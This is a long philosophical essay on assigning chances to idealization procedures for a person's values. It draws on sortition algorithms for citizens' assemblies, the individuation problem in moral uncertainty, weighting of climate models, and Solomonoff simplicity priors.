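Citizens' assemblies use random selection from a population to form a panel of ordinary people, who study a question and recommend a policy. Organizers usually invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel from those who volunteer. Because some groups volunteer more often than others, the organizers set quotas to make the panel resemble the population.

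Suppose half the population is young, so a quota requires 5 young members on a panel of 10. If 20 young people and 80 old people volunteer, each young volunteer has a 25 percent chance of selection (5/20) and each old volunteer has a 6.25 percent chance (5/80). If every volunteer had the same 10 percent chance, the panel would have only two young members on average. The organizers therefore can't both meet the quota and give all the volunteers equal chances.

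Whether this is unfair depends on the reference class. Suppose the organizers invited 1,000 young people and 1,000 old people, and 2 percent of the young and 8 percent of the old volunteered. Young volunteers have a 25 percent chance of selection and old volunteers have a 6.25 percent chance, so everyone invited had the same overall chance, 0.5 percent. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) distinguishes the goal of distributing chances fairly over the pool of volunteers from that of distributing them fairly over the population.

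With several quotas at once, even finding a valid panel is computationally hard. Older algorithms picked members one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later, but didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that makes these chances as equal as the quotas allow. "As equal as possible" can be defined in several ways, and the paper's algorithm, LEXIMIN, uses a definition that protects the volunteers with the lowest chances. It makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

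LEXIMIN starts with a few valid panels, finds the fairest distribution over them, and searches for another panel that would improve it. It repeats this until no panel would improve the distribution, which is then optimal. This way it can find the optimal distribution without listing every valid panel. The computer then draws the final panel from that distribution.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, an algorithm that the UK's Sortition Foundation had used before, on data from ten real assemblies. The pools ranged from 70 to 1,727 people and the panels from 20 to 170. These are four of the ten:

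| Pool | Panel | Equal chance without quotas | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |

In nine of the ten assemblies, LEGACY gave some volunteers a chance close to zero. These people tended to have many characteristics that were common in the pool, such as a university degree. Their greater willingness to volunteer can't have made up for their low chances of selection. The average chance was typically more than a hundred times the lowest, and since 2 to 5 percent of invited people usually respond, nobody can be a hundred times as likely to respond as the average person. Across the ten assemblies, a median of 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had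 under LEXIMIN.

### Equal chances for people or for panels

Each person's chance of being chosen doesn't determine the chance of each possible panel. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev volunteer for a panel of two. If all six pairs are equally likely, each person has a 1/2 chance of being chosen. Each person also has a 1/2 chance if the organizers toss a coin to choose either Ann and Ben or Cara and Dev, but then Ann and Cara can never serve together.

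de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose making every valid panel equally likely. They appeal to Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which here gives a uniform distribution. The method is easy to explain, because it is equivalent to drawing people from the pool at random and starting again whenever the result breaks a quota. In practice this could take forever, so their algorithm, MAXENTROPY, reaches the same distribution by counting panels. It managed to draw a panel in 78 of 86 real cases.

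Making every possible panel equally likely can give people unequal chances of serving, even when equal chances are possible. Suppose a panel of two must contain exactly one woman and exactly one young person, and the volunteers are three young women, three old men, one young man and one old woman. A young woman has to serve with an old man, which allows nine panels, and the young man has to serve with the old woman, which allows one. If the ten panels are equally likely, the young man and the old woman each have a 1/10 chance of serving, while the other six people each have a 3/10 chance. To give all eight people a 1/4 chance, the organizers must select the panel of the young man and the old woman with probability 1/4 and each of the other nine panels with probability 1/12.

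The real cases show the same trade-off. Across 47 assemblies that all the algorithms could handle, the lowest chance of selection for any individual averaged 8.0 percent with LEXIMIN, 3.4 percent with MAXENTROPY and 2.1 percent with LEGACY. But LEXIMIN spreads its probability over few panels, which can exclude many combinations of people. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one quota, such as the one for age, and checked whether the panels still met it, the standard version of LEXIMIN often had no chance of producing a panel that did.

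A second algorithm, FAIRMAXENTROPY, combines the two aims. It takes each person's chance of selection from a method such as LEXIMIN and then makes the choice of panel as random as those chances allow. Panels drawn this way contained about 10 percent more distinct combinations of characteristics than those from standard LEXIMIN. The algorithm is slower, though, and with LEXIMIN's chances it handled only 48 of the 86 cases.

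Other refinements make the lottery easier to check and handle volunteers who lie or drop out. For an assembly in Michigan, organizers converted LEXIMIN's distribution into a list of 1,000 panels and drew a three-digit number with lottery machines, so a volunteer who appeared on 47 panels could see that her chance was 4.7 percent. Flanigan et al. (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, proved how much fairness such a list can preserve. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) adds protection against volunteers who lie about themselves. In the example with 20 young volunteers, an old man who passes as young raises his chance from 6.25 percent to 5/21, or about 24 percent. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) measures equality by both the lowest and the highest chance. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates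 for Citizens' Assemblies*, study how to choose replacements for members who drop out.

Rosa could copy the assemblies and consult a panel of three villagers instead of a single advisor. If she draws three people at random, the chance that all of them put family first is 73 percent. If she sets a quota of one per tradition, the ascetic is certain to serve, while each family-first villager has a 1 in 90 chance.

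de Azevedo and Gölz argue that maximum entropy leaves organizers no discretion, because the distribution follows entirely from the quotas, which they already have to justify. The quotas still matter a great deal. In the pool of eight, dropping the age quota raises the young man's chance from 1/10 to 1/4. Organizers can at least take the proportions of women and young people from a census, whereas Rosa would first have to decide which differences between her neighbours make them members of different traditions.

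## A random procedure from a list: how the options are counted

Rosa could also draw a procedure directly, without advisors. Suppose her list has two procedures. Under full information, she learns every relevant fact and ends with a set of values X. Under reflective equilibrium, she adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together, and ends with a different set, Y. If the two procedures are equally likely to be drawn, X and Y each have a chance of 1/2.

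Philosophers distinguish a narrow and a wide version of reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, Rosa works with the principles and judgements she already has. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Suppose both versions lead to Y. If she lists the two versions separately, her list has three procedures, each with a chance of 1/3, and Y's chance rises to 2/3.

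Anyone who prefers X can respond by splitting full information into learning from books and learning from experience. With m versions of full information and n versions of reflective equilibrium, Y's chance is n/(m + n). A designer can keep drawing such distinctions, as she can with the arguments inside a single procedure, so she can make Y's chance any fraction between 0 and 1 while giving every entry the same probability.

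If Rosa's probabilities express her beliefs about which procedure has authority, she has a good reason to resist the change. Learning that reflective equilibrium comes in two versions is no evidence against full information, so she should leave full information at 1/2 and divide the other half between the two versions. But the same reasoning would support keeping whatever number she started with. If she had first heard of three separate procedures, and only later learned that two of them share a name, then by this reasoning she should have left full information at 1/3.

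### Carnap's two ways of counting

The probabilities can differ even when everyone agrees on the distinctions. Suppose a procedure may meet neither, one or both of two idealizing conditions: making Rosa fully informed and making her values coherent. We can give equal probability to the four combinations, or to the three possible numbers of conditions met.

| Conditions met | Combinations equal | Numbers of conditions equal |
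|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Information only | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Coherence only | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The probability that exactly one condition holds is 1/2 on the first count and 1/3 on the second.

Rudolf Carnap compared these two ways of counting in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). A *state description* specifies which individuals have which properties. A *structure description* groups the state descriptions that differ only in which individual is which. Carnap preferred to make structure descriptions equally likely, because this lets us learn from experience. Suppose we draw two balls, each either red or not. If the four combinations are equally likely, seeing that the first ball is red leaves the chance that the second is red at 1/2. If the three possible numbers of red balls are equally likely, the chance rises to 2/3, because the first ball is red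 with probability 1/2 and both are red with probability 1/3.

This is a good reason for someone making predictions, but Rosa's device doesn't use whether a procedure gives her information to predict whether it makes her coherent. Treating two balls as interchangeable is also more natural than treating information and coherence that way. The choice matters more as the list of conditions grows. With ten conditions, the probability of a procedure that meets all of them is 1/1,024 if every combination of conditions is equally likely, and 1/11 if every number of conditions met is equally likely.

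### Moral theories with slightly different versions

Philosophers face the same difficulty in asking how people should act when they are unsure which moral theory is correct. One answer, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory one is most confident in. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object to it with the case of Sophie, who can save ten people by killing one. She is 60 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism that permits the killing and 40 percent confident in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids it, so her favourite theory permits it. She then realizes that she had been treating two slightly different utilitarian theories as one, and she gives each 30 percent. Her favourite theory is now the non-consequentialist one, which forbids the killing.

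Splitting utilitarianism reduces its influence here because the two forms divide the 60 percent that Sophie had already given to utilitarianism as a whole. Splitting reflective equilibrium increased Y's chance because, in an equal lottery, each new version of a procedure gets its own share, which lowers the chance of everything else on the list.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended a version of My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed that two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain that she will never face a situation where they prescribe different things. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that this rule makes theories far too numerous. Suppose Tracy is 98 percent confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more they matter, so she divides her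 confidence equally among 98 versions that differ only in very rare cases. Her remaining 2 percent goes to utilitarianism, which is therefore her favourite theory. Under My Favourite Theory, she has to do what utilitarianism prescribes even when doing so is wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

If Rosa used this rule for procedures, she could merge the two versions of reflective equilibrium only if she were certain that they would never lead her to different choices. Even a slight chance that they would differ on how often to phone an aunt would require her to count them separately. If the list contained full information and 98 barely distinguishable versions of reflective equilibrium, full information would get a probability of 1/99.

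Gustafsson has since argued against My Favourite Theory in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*. Choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible avoids My Favourite Theory's individuation problem, because Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism together give the killing a 60 percent chance of being permissible, however she divides them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject this rule too, because it ignores how much is at stake according to each theory. Adding up probabilities doesn't help Rosa, because unlike Sophie, she is still looking for the probabilities to add.

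### Giving options a size

The options that moral theories rank can also be split into several, which affects the Borda rule. *Moral Uncertainty* recommends this voting method when theories rank options but don't measure how much better one is than another. Under each theory, an option gains one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. We then multiply its points under each theory by the person's confidence in that theory and add up the results.

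In the book's example, which combines the Switch and Push stories, Sophie can do nothing, divert a runaway train by flicking a switch, or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. Her confidence and the rankings are as follows:

- Utilitarianism (40 percent): switch, then push, then do nothing.
- Simple Kantianism (30 percent): do nothing, then the other two equally.
- Sophisticated Kantianism (30 percent): do nothing, then switch, then push.

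Flicking the switch wins when there are three options. But if Sophie can flick it left or right, and we count these as two options, doing nothing wins.

| Option | Score with one switch option | Score with two switch options | Score with two switch options and a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 | 13⅓ |
| Flick the switch | 50 | 50 for each | 16⅔ for each |
| Push the man | −90 | −160 | −30 |

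The last column shows the book's solution, which uses a measure with a total of 1 to give each option a size. An option's score from a theory is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If the three original options have size 1/3 each, and the two ways of flicking the switch share 1/3 between them, equally or not, the scores are the same as before the split. A measure also allows the rule to handle infinitely many options, since their sizes can still have a finite total.

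The measure keeps the result stable when options split, but the winner depends on the sizes it assigns. Suppose the switch has size 1/2 from the start and the other two options have size 1/4 each. Doing nothing then beats the switch by 15 to 12.5 (the scores from the middle column divided by four), and it still wins however finely we divide the switch. So anyone who thinks that left and right really are two options can build that opinion into the measure.

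Variance normalization also requires a measure. This method puts theories on a common scale when each measures how much better one option is than another in its own units. It rescales the theories' ratings to have the same variance, with the aim of giving equally credible theories equal influence. Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, options A, B, C and D are rated 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory, and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another. Both sets of ratings have a variance of 54. If we split D into two options with no morally relevant difference between them, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so we have to shrink the second theory's ratings by about 5 percent relative to the first's.

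That can change a decision. Suppose someone has 39 percent confidence in the first theory and 61 percent in the second. Before the split, D has a higher expected rating than A (13.4 against 13.1), but afterward A's is slightly higher. If the options have sizes, and the two new ones divide D's size between them, the variances stay at 54 and D remains the better choice.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose taking the sizes from the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities she has before any evidence. Her current degrees of belief about which options she will face and choose change as she learns more and makes decisions, so if those were used, the comparison between theories would change too. The prior is a fact about her psychology on a subjective view of probability, while on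 an objective view there are rational constraints on what it should be. They leave that dispute open, although much of the disagreement about indifference is about those constraints.

Using a measure to size the options answers the objection that splitting an option changes the verdict, but the objection that the sizes are arbitrary is harder to answer. If an option's size depended on the range of bodily movements that would carry it out, fitting a longer handle to the switch could change what Sophie ought to do.

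Procedures could also have sizes. If reflective equilibrium has size 1/2, its two versions can have 1/4 each, and Y's chance stays at 1/2. But someone must first decide that reflective equilibrium is as large as full information. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say that they cannot see how to use a measure to solve the individuation problem for moral theories, and idealization procedures look more like theories than like ways of flicking a switch.

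### Indivisible procedures and families

One remedy is Keynes's requirement that the alternatives be indivisible. In the basic case, this rules out the original list, because reflective equilibrium divides into two procedures. It also rules out Carnap's preferred count, because "exactly one condition holds" divides into two combinations. Giving each combination equal probability meets the requirement only if no combination divides further, and "fully informed but not coherent" surely can be divided, for instance by how Rosa got the information.

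We could stop the division by describing each procedure with a fixed set of yes-or-no settings and counting each complete combination of settings as one indivisible procedure. Suppose full information has three settings, which allow eight combinations, and reflective equilibrium has twelve, which allow 4,096. If all the combinations of full information still lead to X and the rest lead to Y, X's chance is 8/4,104, or about 0.2 percent. X's chance is this low because reflective equilibrium has more details to specify, or because the person who wrote the settings took more interest in it, not because anyone judged full information to be the worse method.

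A second remedy, modelled on Owen's two-stage shuffle, divides the probability equally among families of procedures, then equally among the members of each family. If the two versions of reflective equilibrium form one family, each version has a chance of 1/4 and X keeps its chance of 1/2.

However, the grouping into families is open to dispute. Wide reflective equilibrium requires Rosa to consider many theories and arguments that are new to her, so one could argue that it belongs in the same family as full information, even though it leads to Y.

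| Families | Chance of X | Chance of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each procedure on its own | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Narrow with wide | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wide with full information | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Dividing by families also gives people more reason to want their proposal counted as a new family. A third version of reflective equilibrium would leave X's chance at 1/2, but a new family, such as imitating a person one admires, would reduce it to 1/3. The method works best where people already agree on the main families and disagree only about the variants.

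### Weights that fall with similarity

It seems too crude to say that narrow and wide reflective equilibrium are either one procedure or two. A more flexible approach is to reduce a procedure's weight in proportion to how much it resembles the others. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity of procedures i and j, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical, so each procedure has similarity 1 to itself. The weight of procedure i is then proportional to

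1 / Σⱼ sᵢⱼ.

Suppose full information resembles neither version of reflective equilibrium, and the two versions have similarity s. Full information has weight 1 and each version has weight 1/(1 + s), so X's chance is (1 + s)/(3 + s). This is 1/3 if the versions have nothing in common, 3/7 if their similarity is 0.5, and 1/2 if they are identical. A small disagreement about similarity therefore causes only a small disagreement about X's chance.

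Climate scientists use a formula of this kind when they compare many institutions' models to project the future climate, and they have usually counted each model equally. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) argue in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* that this "model democracy" rests on four assumptions, none of which strictly holds. The first is that the models are reasonably independent, but many share ideas or even large parts of their code. The second is that they are equally plausible, but some match observations much better than others. The third is that they are scattered around the truth, but they may all have the same flaws. The fourth is that the range of their projections represents our uncertainty, but it may be too wide or too narrow.

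Only the first assumption matters for counting. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes explains in *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles* that whether agreement between models is a sign of robustness depends on how independent the models are.

Knutti and colleagues give model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/a²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/b²)],

where the sum runs over all the other models j. Dᵢ measures how far the model is from observations, and Sᵢⱼ measures how far apart models i and j are. The top of the fraction falls as a model fits the observations less well. The bottom adds up its similarity to the other models, plus 1 for itself. The constants a and b control how quickly weight falls with poor performance and how close two models must be to count as similar. A model with no close neighbours keeps all its weight, while two identical models that resemble no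 others get half each.

Knutti and colleagues want a scheme in which adding an exact copy of a model changes nothing. Their formula achieves this if the copied model resembles no other model on the list, but not in general. If narrow and wide reflective equilibrium have similarity 0.5 and someone adds an exact copy of the wide version, the chance of drawing a wide version rises from 0.29 to 0.35, and that of the narrow version falls from 0.29 to 0.22. X's chance hardly changes, at about 0.43. But if the two versions led to different values, someone could still make the values they prefer more likely by copying the version that leads to them.

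One can fix this by choosing the weights wⱼ so that Σⱼ sᵢⱼwⱼ = 1 for every procedure i. Exact copies then split a single weight, and the other procedures keep theirs. But some weights can be negative. If wide reflective equilibrium has similarity 0.6 to both of the other procedures, and those two have similarity 0 to each other, its weight is about −0.71, which cannot be a chance in a lottery.

Either formula needs a way of measuring similarity. Knutti and colleagues say that their choice of distance is partly subjective, as are the choices of which variables to compare and how to combine them. The result also depends on the constant b. If narrow and wide reflective equilibrium are one unit apart, X's chance is 0.34 when b is 0.5, 0.41 when b is 1 and 0.47 when b is 2. As b increases, the chance rises from near 1/3, its value if the two versions count as separate procedures, towards 1/2,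 its value if they count as one.

We also have to decide whether to compare what procedures do or the results they produce. Knutti and colleagues compare the models' results. They acknowledge that independent models become more alike as they approach the truth, so the formula may unjustly reduce their weights. They think the problem is minor in their data, because models are typically much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other.

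The danger is greater for procedures. Suppose five unrelated procedures lead to Y and one leads to X. If we measure similarity by endpoints, the five count as one and Y's chance is 1/2. If we measure it by the steps Rosa goes through, the five count separately and Y's chance is 5/6. Someone who hopes that ideal selves will converge will want convergence to count in Y's favour, so they should compare steps. A subjectivist can't treat the agreement as evidence of a value independent of the procedures, but might still prefer values that Rosa would reach in many different ways.

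### What procedures could be tested against

Climate scientists can consider how well models match observations, as well as their similarity to each other. Knutti and colleagues tested their scheme on Arctic sea ice. Some models simulate almost no September ice today, and others project more in 2100 than there is now. The researchers scored the models on the extent of the ice, its recent trend, and average temperatures and their variability. Under a scenario with moderate emissions, the weighted models project a nearly ice-free Arctic September by 2100, with a very likely range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range is too wide to support a conclusion.

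Observations have helped make it acceptable to weight climate models unequally. Reto Knutti had already questioned equal weighting in *The end of model democracy?* (2010), and RealClimate (2021), a site run by climate scientists, wrote that the sixth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had "finally buried" it. But a good match with today's climate doesn't guarantee a good projection. Knutti and colleagues think it makes little sense to ask which model is best, and more sense to ask which models are adequate for predicting a particular quantity.

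Where Rosa's values depend on ordinary facts, we can check a procedure against those facts, much as we would check a hypothesis against observations. If a procedure leaves her thinking that a rotten hull is sound, that counts against it. But full information passes this test by definition, and the test doesn't help with the conflicts that remain once she knows everything.

Rosa's firmest moral judgements might serve as a second kind of data. A procedure that ends with her enjoying cruelty could lose nearly all its weight, like a climate model in which the Arctic ice has already melted. This is a reasonable way to exclude brainwashing but a poor way to choose between X and Y, because narrow reflective equilibrium starts from those judgements and is likely to preserve most of them. The comparison with climate models is also limited, because sea ice doesn't depend on which model we use to predict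 it, whereas a subjectivist thinks that idealization may correct even Rosa's firmest judgements. People who believe in independent facts about value can say what a procedure ought to match, but they would have to know some of those facts before they could score any procedure.

Knutti and colleagues use another test that doesn't require observations of the future. They treat each model in turn as the truth, weight the others accordingly, and check how well they predict that model's future. We could similarly treat each procedure's endpoint as correct and count how many of the others reach it. In the basic case with three procedures, narrow and wide reflective equilibrium reach the same endpoint, so each has one match, while full information has none. But if we divide full information into books and experience, those two match each other just as well as narrow and wide do.

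## Weighting procedures by simplicity

One could write every procedure as a computer program and weight it by the program's length, instead of listing procedures and dividing the probability among them. A procedure whose shortest program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. That length is called the procedure's Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Ray Solomonoff proposed weights of this kind in 1964 as part of a theory of prediction.

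Solomonoff wanted to predict how a sequence of zeros and ones will continue. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a long run of zeros. A two-line program can print zeros forever, but a program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones is longer because it needs a counter. The shorter program gets more weight, so after ten zeros we should apparently expect another zero.

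Each program's weight is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for every bit. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, and dividing each weight by the total turns them into probabilities. This works even for infinitely many procedures, which can't all have equal probabilities. Nobody has to draw up the list of procedures, since it contains every procedure a computer could carry out.

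Splitting a procedure into versions also distorts the weights less. Suppose reflective equilibrium takes 100 bits to specify, and specifying the narrow or the wide version takes one more. Each version has a weight of 2^−101, so together they weigh as much as the original.

However, some of the shortest programs are useless. A program that returns Rosa's present values unchanged might take 10 bits, which would give it about 10²⁷ times the weight of a careful procedure that takes 100. A program that returns no values is just as short. To exclude such programs, someone has to write a test for what counts as idealization, which requires many of the same judgments as listing the procedures by hand.

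### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose two languages give these lengths:

| Language | Full information | Reflective equilibrium | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 bits | 103 bits | 8 to 1 |
| Second | 105 bits | 102 bits | 1 to 8 |

If these are the only two procedures, full information gets a probability of 8/9 in the first language and 1/9 in the second. The first language might have a built-in instruction for looking up facts, and the second might have one for comparing principles with cases.

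Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If we toss a coin a million times and record the results as a string of bits, that string almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary computer, so its probability is about 2^−1,000,000. But we can build a second computer that prints the string whenever its program is a single 0. If the program starts with 1, the second computer ignores that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. It can do everything the first can, with programs one bit longer, but the string now has a probability above 1/2. A designer could reserve the 0 for her favourite procedure in the same way.

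### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual defence is the invariance theorem. A program written in language V will run in language U if we put an interpreter for V in front of it, which Solomonoff called the "translation instructions". Let c be the length of the longer of the two interpreters, from V to U or from U to V. Then for every procedure r,

|K_U(r) − K_V(r)| ≤ c,

where K_U(r) and K_V(r) are the lengths of its shortest programs in the two languages.

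The constant c is the same for all procedures, however long they are. But switching languages can lengthen one procedure by c bits and shorten another by c bits, so the difference between their lengths can change by up to 2c bits and the odds by a factor of up to 2^(2c), or 4^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the same bound for weights rescaled to add up to 1, and warns that the bound may be large because it grows exponentially with the length of the translation. In the table, c must be at least 5. If it is exactly 5, the odds could change by a factor of up to 1,024, though they actually change by a factor of 64. In that case, we can be sure that the two languages agree on which procedure is simpler only if the lengths differ by more than 10 bits.

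The theorem doesn't guarantee that c is small, and no single c works for all pairs of languages. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes Kolmogorov, who doubted that anyone could choose a language non-arbitrarily but expected reasonable languages to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits hardly matters for the complexity of *War and Peace*, his example. But for a procedure of about 100 bits, a change of 100 bits multiplies or divides the weight by about 10³⁰.

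According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field deal with the problem by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine (a machine that can emulate all the others). Rosa can't do the same, because her device needs the size of each procedure's chance, and the only thing true on every such machine is that the chance is positive.

### Why the choice washes out in prediction

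In prediction, the evidence eventually outweighs the choice of language. Suppose the two rows of the table described hypotheses about the weather instead of procedures, and each day's weather was twice as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second. After 20 days, starting odds of 8 to 1 on the first hypothesis would grow to about 8.4 million to 1, and starting odds of 1 to 8 would grow to about 131,000 to 1. The two results would still differ by a factor of 64, but both would give the first hypothesis a probability above 99.999 percent.

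Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, bounds the loss of a predictor that mixes many hypotheses. The loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability assigned to what happened, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight w by at most −log₂ w. If a change of language lowers that weight from 2^−100 to 2^−105, the bound on the excess rises by five bits, however long the sequence is.

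This doesn't happen with idealization procedures, because no observation can show whether full information or reflective equilibrium gives Rosa the right values. If the choice of language gives them starting odds of 8 to 1, the odds stay there. The constant, which a forecaster can ignore after a few weeks, may therefore decide the outcome of Rosa's lottery.

Even in prediction, the reassurance has limits. Neth points out that nobody can compute Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, and that computable approximations to them may never come to agree. The choice can also continue to matter when a system has to act on its predictions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

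Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" around any computable policy. It puts most of its weight on a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and this world has 99 percent of the weight. The agent then follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than about 0.01 from it. Since it never departs from the policy, it never discovers that doing so would not have ended its rewards. If the policy predicts only every third bit correctly, the agent does worse than random guessing.

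*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can reduce this problem. An agent that tries other actions learns how much reward they bring. If Rosa tries out a procedure, she learns what it would lead her to value, but she still has no independent score for comparing it with other procedures.

### Looking for a natural language

If evidence can't correct the choice of language, we need to choose well at the start. Müller tried to do this by weighting the computers themselves, on the idea that unnatural computers are hard to emulate. The computer with the built-in string can emulate the ordinary one by adding a single bit, but the ordinary computer needs the whole million-bit string to emulate it.

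To turn this into a distribution, Müller imagined a random walk among universal computers. Once a computer has read one bit of its input, it treats the rest as some other computer would, so each random bit moves the walk to a new computer. The walk avoids moves to computers that aren't universal. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer approached a fixed value, that value would be the computer's weight. Averaging over the computers with these weights would give probabilities that didn't depend on choosing one computer.

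But the walk doesn't settle into a stable distribution over computers. Müller constructed an infinite chain of universal computers in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities stays above 0.28, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least that probability of never returning to its starting point. In the long run, every computer's share of the time falls to zero.

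Müller also gives a more general reason for pessimism. The set of all universal computers stays the same if we consistently rename their outputs, so a distribution that respects this symmetry must give an output and its renamed version the same probability. But renaming can turn one output into infinitely many others, which can't all have the same positive probability. Some smaller sets of computers do have a stable distribution, but renaming turns each of these sets into another that is just as good. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine will face this ambiguity.

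Later work hasn't removed the dependence on the choice of universal machine. Bauwens and colleagues show that a stricter definition of a universal machine leaves the same complexity functions to choose from. For some universal machines, every complexity is an even number, so odds of 8 to 1 between two procedures could never arise. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines but obtains the same class of priors as before.

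We could also choose the machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would pick because they expect others to pick it. This would limit a designer's influence, especially if people chose the machine before anyone knew which procedures had short programs on it. But no algorithm can find the shortest program for every procedure, so in practice we would have to use the shortest known programs. A designer who shortened the program for her favourite procedure by ten bits would multiply that procedure's weight by 1,024, and she would have little reason to work as hard on the others.

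### Telling preferences from errors

Simplicity might still help with an earlier step, which is working out what Rosa wants now. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that we know exactly what a person would do in every situation. They divide this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which describes how she turns her wants into actions, mistakes included. If Rosa buys the boat with the rotten hull, all of these fit:

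- She wants a sound boat and forgot to check the hull.
- She wants nothing, and her planner is just a list of what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of what we would naturally suppose, and always acts against her wants.

These accounts all predict the same behaviour, so no observation of her can rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity doesn't help much to choose between them. A short program can turn any correct account of Rosa into the second or the third, so these are at most a few bits longer than the simplest account. Turning the first into the fourth takes little more than two minus signs. The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which such operations are short. They also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer than the simplest one, because human biases are so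 intricate.

Someone could reply that the sensible account may be the simplest. The list of everything Rosa would ever do is very long, and the shortest way to generate it might be to describe her wants and her typical mistakes. The conjecture's reasoning may also apply too widely, because a similar argument can be made about physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a single "law" stating that this exact history happens would be only slightly longer than the simplest description. Yet we don't usually conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

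This is a good reply to the conjecture, and the proven results don't rule it out. If "a few bits" means ten, the sensible account could have about a thousand times the weight of the empty ones. But Rosa may not have a single reward function to recover, and the reversed account would still be nearly as short. We can also divide up her behaviour however we like if we only want to predict it, but to idealize her values we have to know which parts are mistakes.

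We can't learn a person's preferences just by collecting more observations of the same kind. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, without assumptions about people's default habits, their choices between pairs of options fit any set of preferences. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds in which the records of a person's behaviour are identical but the person prefers different actions. Any method that uses only the record must be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds. Experiments, justified assumptions or reliable statements from the person can help. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) obtains guarantees by assuming that the agent makes mistakes in a particular way that makes better actions more likely than worse ones.

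Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions". A procedure that corrects Rosa's errors needs them too, because it has to specify what counts as an error. Stating these assumptions takes extra bits, so weighting by simplicity favours procedures that leave them out.

### Simplicity without a truth to find

Hutter (2011) says in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* that the most important reason to prefer simple theories is that they tend to predict better in new but related situations. A subjectivist can't use this reason to prefer simple idealization procedures, because on that view there are no correct values for the procedures to predict. Even in forecasting, the guarantee Sterkenburg describes doesn't depend on simplicity, since it holds for any positive weights.

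When we seek reflective equilibrium in ethics, we could still weigh simple principles against particular judgements in whatever way works best in physics or mathematics, where we can check the answers. But we adopted that standard for its accuracy, so it is unclear why it should apply to values, where there is nothing to be accurate about. We could use it in physics and a different standard for values.

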